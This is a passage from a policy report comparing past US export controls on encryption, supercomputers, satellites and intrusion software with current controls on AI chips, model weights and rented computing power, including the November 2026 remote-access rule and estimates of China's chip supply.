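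The American government first sought the kind of control over encryption research that it had over nuclear information, and failed. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, had hoped a committee would support such control, but the committee recommended only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. The government was left with export law, under which the State Department already classed encryption as a munition. Each export therefore needed its own licence naming the customer, and officials did not have to consider whether the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere.

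#### Key length as the line

A 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security gave quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The government's own standard used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to try them all.

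A limit on key length didn't separate military users from civilian ones, because a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is strong enough for a military secret. Keys of a given length also became easier to break as computers got faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

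In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the matter. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's human-readable source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge it.

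Diffie and Landau argue that export controls were remarkably effective at keeping strong encryption out of ordinary products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, and it made clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Companies therefore tended to sell everyone the weak version, which left Americans with poorer security too. The controls did little to stop a careful adversary, such as a foreign spy, who could use PGP. But most people and businesses used whatever came with their software, so the controls were a considerable success for an agency that collects messages in bulk.

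#### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Showing encryption software to a foreigner counted as an export, so a researcher might need permission before posting code online or discussing it at a conference with foreigners in the room. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California when the dispute began, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, both sued, arguing that requiring a licence to publish code unconstitutionally restrained speech.

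The government replied that it was regulating what the software could do, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Courts were split, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* found that their rulings generally depended on whether the judge saw the code as mainly expressive or mainly functional. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein and struck down the licensing rules, but a few months later it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In April 2000 another appeals court held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the government's rewritten rules. The two cases gave code some protection as speech but did not settle how much the government may restrict it.

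#### The relaxations of 1996 to 2000

The first large change came at the end of 1996, when *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved export controls on most commercial encryption to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they agreed to develop, within two years, a "key recovery" system that would let the authorities obtain a spare key. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports with longer keys to insurers, medical users and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

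In January 2000 the American government began letting companies export encryption with keys of any length, after a technical review, to non-government users everywhere except seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Foreign nationals no longer needed a licence to work on encryption for American firms. In October the government eased the rules further for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, which was creating its own licence-free zone. The new policy seemed to satisfy industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, but privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

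The growing harm that the controls did to commerce probably explains the retreat better than foreign competition, the usual explanation. Once people began to shop and bank online, weak encryption exposed ordinary commerce to thieves, and software companies had far more sales to lose. Officials did not think that foreign competition had defeated the controls. In 2000 the U.S. Department of Commerce still reported that they could be "very effective", because few countries could make highly sophisticated products and most of those were friendly. A year later the department conceded that the number of such countries was growing, but kept the same conclusion. Allied agreement had actually improved in December 1998, when the Wassenaar members ended a blanket exemption for mass-market software and agreed to review products with keys longer than 64 bits.

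The old limits on encryption exports were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed. Selling weaker versions of American AI abroad could carry a similar risk, since a deliberately weakened product can remain in use long after the policy behind it has ended.

### Computers

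Export controls on computers applied above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They were manageable in the 1980s because there were few supercomputers and the United States and Japan made nearly all of them. The two countries agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to others. In 1993 the United States raised its thresholds unilaterally, and Japan protested that the new ones were too loose.

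From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, while states such as Iran and North Korea could get almost nothing. The argument was mostly about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table shows the general thresholds up to 1994 and the tier 3 thresholds from 1996, most of them taken from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
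|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 (2,000 under the agreement with Japan) |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 for military users; 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users; 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002, in force March 2002 | 190,000 |

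The threshold rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Much of this increase was unavoidable, because keeping the old threshold would have meant licensing home computers. An ordinary desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

A computer of a given speed was no less useful to a military after the threshold rose. According to a much-repeated story, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By the late 1990s China could buy a much faster computer for civilian use without a licence. Officials raised the threshold as the market sold faster computers, because they could not hope to control those that were already widely sold.

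Speed was also becoming a poor measure. Buyers could link many cheap machines, each under the limit, to work on one problem. MTOPS also did not account for how fast a computer fetched data from memory or how well its processors were connected, both of which affect real performance. A government-commissioned Stanford study had called it a poor benchmark in 1995. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members approved a new measure based on trillions of weighted calculations per second.

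#### Did officials raise the threshold too fast?

Industry said that foreign firms would supply whatever American firms could not. Congress's audit office, the GAO, checked this claim for the last increase. The President's report had named ten companies, American and foreign, that would be selling 190,000-MTOPS servers by early 2002, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, the American firm Unisys, was doing so. Officials had done no formal study of foreign availability, explaining that industry had already made its case informally. They had also acted without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had earlier found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 relaxation lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable.

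In its defence, the State Department argued that countries could cluster smaller machines anyway, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. Industry may also have exaggerated the sales at stake. In 2004 American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3 per cent of their worldwide total, and licence applications for sales of computer equipment, technology and software there came to only about $35 million.

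Still, the industry was right about the general direction, though wrong about the date. The argument for delay was that denying others the technology for a year or two might be worthwhile, but nobody in government had done the work to find out. With AI, too, the companies that know most about foreign rivals will often be those that stand to lose sales from restrictions.

Enforcement was patchy throughout. After the United States refused several applications, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers anyway and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. Moving them to a commercial centre in the same town took two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute, and it was returned to the United States that November. By January 2002 American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on computers already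 sold, though some of those computers were by then too slow to matter.

### Satellites

Commercial communications satellites came under the Commerce Department's milder export rules in 1996, but for less than three years. American companies were launching satellites on Chinese rockets, and Congress heard allegations that two of them, Loral and Hughes, might have passed technology to China in the process. Satellite launch rockets have much in common with long-range missiles, so an engineer who helps explain why a launch failed may also be helping to improve missiles. In the defence act for 1999, Congress moved satellites and their components back to the munitions list from 15 March of that year. The stricter rules covered sales to allies as well as to China.

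American satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets, which was the export control's narrowest aim. Its effect on Chinese missiles is much harder to judge, because China had its own missile programme and kept improving it.

The debate since then has mostly been about how much the rules have hurt American manufacturers. Industry groups pointed to a fall in their share of world satellite sales, from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to well under half some years later. The size of the fall depends on whether analysts count orders or revenue, and whether they include government satellites, for which foreign firms usually could not compete. Operators ordered only a couple of dozen large satellites a year, so a few contracts could change the shares substantially. The telecommunications crash of 2001 and better European products would have hurt American firms under any rules.

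There is more direct evidence that the rules lost American manufacturers some sales. The European manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, advertised a satellite as "ITAR-free", meaning it contained no parts covered by the American munitions rules. Chinese operators bought several and launched them on Chinese rockets. The firm ended the line around 2013, after American investigators found that an American supplier had wrongly labelled some of its components as free of those rules. The episode supports the industry's complaint that customers were leaving to avoid the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules caused most of the loss in market share. It also shows that a product designed to avoid a country's controls can still depend on parts they cover without its maker realising.

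Because Congress had put satellites on the munitions list by statute, officials could not remove them when the harm became clear. In January 2013, Congress returned that power to the President. In 2014, the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, kept sensitive military ones on the munitions list, and continued to bar sales to China. This correction took fifteen years, whereas presidents had revised the computer threshold seven times in under a decade.

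### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for breaking into computers and phones, after reports that Western companies had sold such tools to repressive governments. The control covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The members left out the software itself because they knew it spreads easily and sits on its victims' machines.

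In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on intrusion software. Researchers often write code that exploits a security flaw to show that it exists, then send the code to the program's maker so that engineers can fix it. Attackers can use much the same information. Security companies objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer, or even to share one with their own staff abroad. The department shelved its proposal and went back to the arrangement's other members.

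In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks from their export controls on intrusion software. A narrower American rule came into force only in March 2022. The exemption protected defenders, but the controls reduced abusive sales modestly at best. Licensing stops a sale only if the government issuing the licence wants to stop it. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but follows much of its control list, licensed NSO Group to sell spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

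### How the cases compare

The table compares the historical cases with three parts of an AI system. Its entries are rough judgements, and for the older cases they describe the years when each control was most disputed.

| Item | Ease of copying | Number of suppliers | Physical bottleneck | Foreign availability | Civilian market | Allied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear information | Easy once known | One, then several | None for the data | Low, then rising | None, then power companies | Poor; Britain cut off |
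| Fissile material | Impossible; each kilogram takes new production | Very few | Enrichment plants and reactors | Low | Small, then power companies | Strong from about 1970 |
| Encryption | Very easy | Few large vendors, many programmers | None | High for code, lower for popular products | Huge | Loose |
| Fast computers | Hard, but buyers can cluster | Few, then many | Advanced processors | Disputed, rising | Large | Strong under CoCom, then loose |
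| Satellites | Hard | A handful | Specialised parts and launch | Fairly high | Modest | Poor; Europe kept selling |
| Intrusion software | Very easy | Many | None | High | Security firms | Agreed on paper, uneven in practice |
| AI chips | Very hard | Very few | Leading-edge factories | Low, rising | Huge | Partial |
| AI weights | Very easy for anyone who has the file | Few at the frontier | Chips to train and run them | High for models some months behind | Huge | Little |
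| Hosted AI | Users cannot copy the weights, but can collect outputs | Few at the frontier | The provider's data centres | As for weights | Huge | Little |

Controls lasted longest where each new unit had to be made in a large, specialised plant. Fissile material is the clearest example, and the only one in which nearly all the major suppliers eventually cooperated. Several of these features occur together, though, so six cases are too few to tell which of them made controls last. Governments also tried hardest to control what they feared most, and they feared nuclear weapons far more than encryption.

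Growing commercial value pushed American policy toward looser controls in nearly every case, because power companies wanted reactors and fuel, online businesses needed encryption, and computer and satellite makers wanted foreign sales. Tightening usually followed a security scare, such as the Soviet spying of 1946 or the Chinese launches of the 1990s. This pattern fits a narrower version of the argument that rising value leads to tighter control, in which military value drives restriction while commercial value mostly raises its economic cost.

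But America made or had a large part in all of these decisions, in decades when American firms led most of these markets and expected to gain from open trade. A government that fears losing a commercial lead may behave differently, as China did with its methods for making battery materials. Cremean argues that ideas from weapons non-proliferation often prove impractical for products whose sale also benefits society and serves foreign policy. The record mostly supports this, although controls on computers and encryption lasted for years anyway.

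### Weights, chips and hosted services

AI weights look most like encryption software, since both are files that anyone can copy in full at almost no cost, but weights are far larger and need far more hardware to run. The encryption program PGP fitted into a book, and a scanner could turn the pages back into a working program. The weights of a two-trillion-parameter model, printed as two characters per byte with 3,000 characters to a page, would fill about 1.3 billion pages. No one could read those pages for their ideas, which may weaken the claim that weights are speech. PGP also ran on any home computer, whereas a frontier model needs a cluster of expensive chips.

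Model weights are of little use without chips to run them, just as a bomb design is of little use without plutonium. But no ordinary business ever needed plutonium metal, while data centres all over the world hold chips that can run a large model. Someone who stole a copy of the weights could rent those chips. A stolen model also goes out of date as better ones appear, whereas the bomb designs of 1945 would still work.

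Born-classified secrecy would be a poor fit for AI developers. It worked under the 1946 Act when a few thousand cleared scientists knew the secrets and the government paid for nearly all the work, but even then Congress made room for industry after only eight years. Most of the basic methods behind today's AI models are already public, and several developers in at least two rival countries have independently built models near the frontier. The Act's drafters could not separate basic science from technical detail even in a field with a single government project. Officials would find this harder in AI, where the same paper on training methods may be useful for building both a chatbot and a weapon.

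AI chips resemble the fast computers of the 1990s. Officials define both by performance, buyers can link many weaker units together, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated as the technology improves. Governments relaxed the computer controls as ordinary processors from many firms caught up with supercomputers. The most advanced AI chips are harder to replace because so few factories can make them. A rival would need its own version of those factories, which is closer to building a uranium enrichment plant than to linking office computers.

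Intrusion software is the most familiar example of how hard it is to separate attack from defence. The Wassenaar members needed four years to exempt legitimate research from a rule on tools far simpler than a frontier model. The June order on Anthropic's models left no time for such a correction. It also lacked even a crude measure like key length or MTOPS. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* quotes a commentator who criticised the order for having no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous.

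Hosted access is most like the nuclear material that the US government lent out before 1964. Products that companies shipped and could not get back are not a close match. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission could supply hospitals and laboratories with amounts too small for a bomb while still owning the material. It had to recall the material from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for an undeclared purpose. An AI provider can limit or close an account in much the same way, and far faster. Unlike the commission, though, it cannot recall what it has already supplied, because the customer may have saved the answers or used them for distillation.

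## Restricting the chips and data centres that AI needs

The United States began with chips because they are the part of an AI system most like ordinary cargo. To stop a sale, officials need to deal with only a few companies, chiefly Nvidia and TSMC. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips that they are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems and found that the largest contain over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

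Counting is much harder below that scale. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. A server with eight chips fits in a van, and satellites can't show who is renting it. Officials can find a large data centre fairly easily, but they need company records to learn who owns the chips inside and who uses them.

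### From the 2022 controls to the H200 sales

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. It defined these chips by how much arithmetic they could do and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that did as much arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the speed of data exchange from the definition, so those versions needed licences too.

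The main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Commerce required licences for them too in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

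The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the controls beyond shipments of chips to China. Since November 2023, sales to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence wherever the buyer is located, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So a firm in Shanghai can't avoid the requirement by buying through its branch in Kuala Lumpur. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, to the controlled items.

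#### The country tiers of the Diffusion Rule

In its last days the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and separately controlled the weights of some closed models. The number of chips a country could get would have depended on its tier.

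| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 (790 million TPP), with small orders exempt and more for approved data-centre companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Close to a total ban |

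The caps made some sense as a precaution against leaks. If officials can't tell which chips in a country will end up serving a rival, they can at least limit how many go there. But most buyers in tier 2 had nothing to do with China, and Poland, a NATO ally, faced the same cap as Malaysia. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from industry and American allies.

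#### Permission to sell to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would consider applications case by case, and a maker could send China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips. Only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

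AI became more valuable throughout these years, yet American policy on chips tightened, loosened and tightened again. The administration that took office in 2025 gave more weight than its predecessor to lost sales and to the annoyance of allies. Someone looking only at AI's rising value would not have predicted that change.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese firms could still rent access to chips they could not buy. BIS had treated rented computing power as outside its regulations since 2009, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position, without abandoning it, by regulating the chips used to supply rented computing power. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know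 the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies.

Those companies are the ones headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) counts a subsidiary as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the subsidiary is registered. Officials will review applications case by case. Recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt.

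A large amount means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Running for three months at 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth of the usual estimates for training GPT-4, a 2023 model. The government says it wants to stop Chinese companies training advanced models, but a limit this low will also affect much ordinary business. A low limit does make evasion harder. To stay within it, a Chinese developer that wanted 100,000 H100s would have to spread them over more than 130 separate data centres. Morrison Foerster points out that the limit applies to the combined total of data centres networked to share work, so the developer could not use those sites together for one training run.

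The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. An operator that bought them for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit. Operators that were already renting chips this way on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they face restrictions on future exports.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for customers with no link to China. The government considers chips sent there unusually likely to be passed on. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the government receives monthly reports. The exemption covers only this licence, so an American cloud company can fill a data centre in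 Singapore without it but still needs a separate licence before renting a large cluster there to a Chinese firm.

The export rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. This makes some sense, because American officials can inspect those data centres and a court can shut them down.

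The rule appeared amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. This timing fits the older pattern of tightening restrictions after a security scare. The push also seems to have come from outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

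### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor owns 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips that it bought in 2024. It rents 1,000 of them to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese technology group, and the subsidiary uses them to train a language model. Before November 2026 this was generally legal. The subsidiary would have needed a licence to buy the chips, but renting them from the Malaysian company did not count as an export.

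The operator now has to find out who ultimately owns its customer. The parent is in China, so the operator adds up the computing power it supplies. Its 1,000 chips, at 15,800 TPP each, total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. Because the rental began before the rule, the operator has until 17 February to get a licence if it wants to keep the contract.

| Variation | TPP supplied to Chinese-owned firms | Licence needed? |
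|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for training a language model | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 700 H100s for the same purpose | 11.1 million | No |
| 700 in Johor and 100 in a linked data centre | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s used only for an online shop's recommendations | 15.8 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s for training, with an American company as the operator | 15.8 million | Yes |
| The Malaysian operator imports 200 new chips for local hospitals | None | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
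| An American operator imports the same 200 chips | None | No, but reports are due |

The recommendation exemption may be hard to enforce. The same chips can switch between running a shop's recommendations and training a language model, and an American official would have to rely on the operator's records to know how they were used.

Something similar was happening in Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a data centre there for the Chinese group Alibaba. In late November the United States put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five other related companies on its trade blacklist. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia then told its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

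Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. An unnamed former project manager told Mustaffa that operators had been reserving electricity for Chinese demand that might not come. His or her guess was that up to half of the future capacity customers had signed for in South-east Asia might never appear. But Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks had already paused loans for related projects and that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-east Asian countries.

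### How much computing power does China have?

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, estimates the power capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. The campus is in Inner Mongolia and belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The researchers bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. The type, size and number of units show how much heat a building can get rid of, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can draw. The researchers excluded one zone because it had too little cooling for AI chips. The four remaining buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and water vapour and blurred fan blades in the images suggested that some were running.

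They then worked out which chips were probably inside from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips come into use four months after they are sold. They estimated that the three buildings they judged to be operating held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest. The range is 3 to 12 per cent, counting only the uncertainty about Horinger.

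Comparing single sites is mainly useful for judging who can train the largest models, since training works best with chips close together. How many people a country's AI can serve depends more on the total capacity of all its data centres.

#### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. It puts the number smuggled by then at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By its estimate, these chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, which would give China about 9 per cent in total.

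The estimate combines evidence from the export side and the Chinese side of the trade. For the export side, the researchers counted the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this count to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the likely sales of each. The median was 530,000 for the export side and 700,000 for the Chinese side. The similarity of these figures is somewhat reassuring, but they are based partly on the same cases. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion.

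Trade statistics also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Different recording methods may explain some of that gap, because China records where goods were made and other countries may record where they sent them. Nanos and colleagues argue that the servers' average value, $350,000 to $450,000 each, shows that they contain AI chips. They believe that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the restrictions, nearly nine times the power that Horinger now uses for computing.

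The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to track chips after they are sold, and to tell smuggling from renting. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

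Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The controls therefore had large gaps before November 2026, but they still raised costs, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price.

### Do the controls slow China or build up its chip industry?

The controls slow China most clearly in manufacturing. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

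Huawei's main constraint for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, caused partly by American controls. Many of its best chips in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Restrictions on lithography machines also limit SMIC, the Chinese firm that makes Huawei's chips, to about half the transistor density that TSMC can achieve.

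The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, on which a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia ships in 2026. The council's claim about imports is more credible. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

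Others argue that the controls help China's chip industry by increasing demand for its chips. Chinese developers had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips while Nvidia's were freely available. Now many have to, and each one that switches makes it easier for the next. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones. Huawei has more orders than it can fill and has put off selling its AI chips abroad, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

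The developer DeepSeek has been through much of this change. Soon after H20 sales resumed in 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western chips and that using Huawei's had delayed the training of its next model. By September 2026 DeepSeek reportedly planned to install 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so the order would roughly equal Horinger's present capacity. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's order would take about half of that year's supply.

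DeepSeek's order fits both claims because they concern different controls. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines stop it from supplying them. A government that kept the restrictions on finished chips but dropped the others would give Huawei both a protected market and the means to supply it.

Recent experience suggests that selling China more finished chips may not win those customers back. China restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed them, and it imported only a small fraction of the H200s that the January rule could have permitted. By then Beijing itself was protecting Huawei's market. The American controls may well have prompted that policy, but lifting them three years later did not undo it.

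The value of the controls also depends on how long they delay China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Some time after that, China may have its own advanced lithography machines, which would give it a chip industry that American licences can't restrict. The controls would then have delayed China by several years but created a stronger competitor in the 2030s. That trade-off is worthwhile if the most dangerous uses of AI arrive before 2030, but not if most of the value comes later.

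Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, even though Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia. Smuggled and rented chips probably explain part of this, and efficient training and distillation explain some of the rest. The November rule will help show how much the rented chips mattered. If it is enforced and the chips mattered a great deal, Chinese developers should fall further behind during 2027.

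## Defining which models may not leave the country

Chip makers publish the speed of their chips, so officials can restrict chips above a chosen speed. No comparable figure exists for what an AI model can do. Two models of the same size may differ widely in ability, and a single model does better when its user lets it work for longer. But the law still needs some definition, because developers would not know which models a rule against exporting "powerful AI" covered. Since 2020, American and Chinese officials have tried defining restricted AI by its function, training compute, name, training data, size and world ranking.

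### Software that reads satellite images

In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to send one kind of AI software to any country except Canada. The software trained neural networks, the type of program behind nearly all modern AI, to find objects in satellite and aerial images. It could help an army look for missile launchers or a city count swimming pools.

BIS required a licence only for software that performed all four of these functions: it let a user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface; evened out differences in the examples' scale, colour and rotation; trained a network on them; and used that network to find the object in new images.

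A company could check its own product against that description fairly quickly. But the description was so narrow that a company could avoid it by leaving out the graphical interface, which a skilled analyst doesn't need. It also covered only software "specially designed" for the task, so the 2020 wording would not cover the many general-purpose models that can now pick out vehicles in an aerial photograph. BIS made the entry temporary, for a year at first, and renewed it more than once.

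### Weights above 10²⁶ operations

Listing functions doesn't work for a model that can do thousands of things. The Biden administration used training compute instead, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the same threshold for export licences. This threshold is about 2.6 times the compute Meta reported for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model of 2024.

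The rule would have required a developer to get a licence before sending the weights of a closed model above the threshold to most of the world, and officials would normally have refused. Companies based in the United States and its 18 close partners were largely exempt. Fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training) counted toward the threshold along with the main training run. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American controls.

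Published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Closed models were also exempt if they were less powerful than the best published model, so the definition took foreign availability into account. If a Chinese laboratory published a very strong model, American companies could have exported any weaker closed model without officials having to revise the compute threshold. But someone would still have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, and officials had hoped to avoid that judgment by counting training operations.

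The control on model weights was never properly tested, because the US government rescinded the whole Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The strongest complaints about the rule had been about chips and cloud services. In March 2025, for example, Google objected to "disproportionate burdens on US cloud service providers", China Daily reported.

Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department defined its targets by name in its letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel for the department to treat an AI model as an item under export law at all. Naming models is exact, and officials can do it before anyone has agreed how to measure ability. But names go out of date even faster than numerical thresholds, because the developer's next model would need another letter, and so would a competitor's equally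 capable one.

### China's Announcement No. 48

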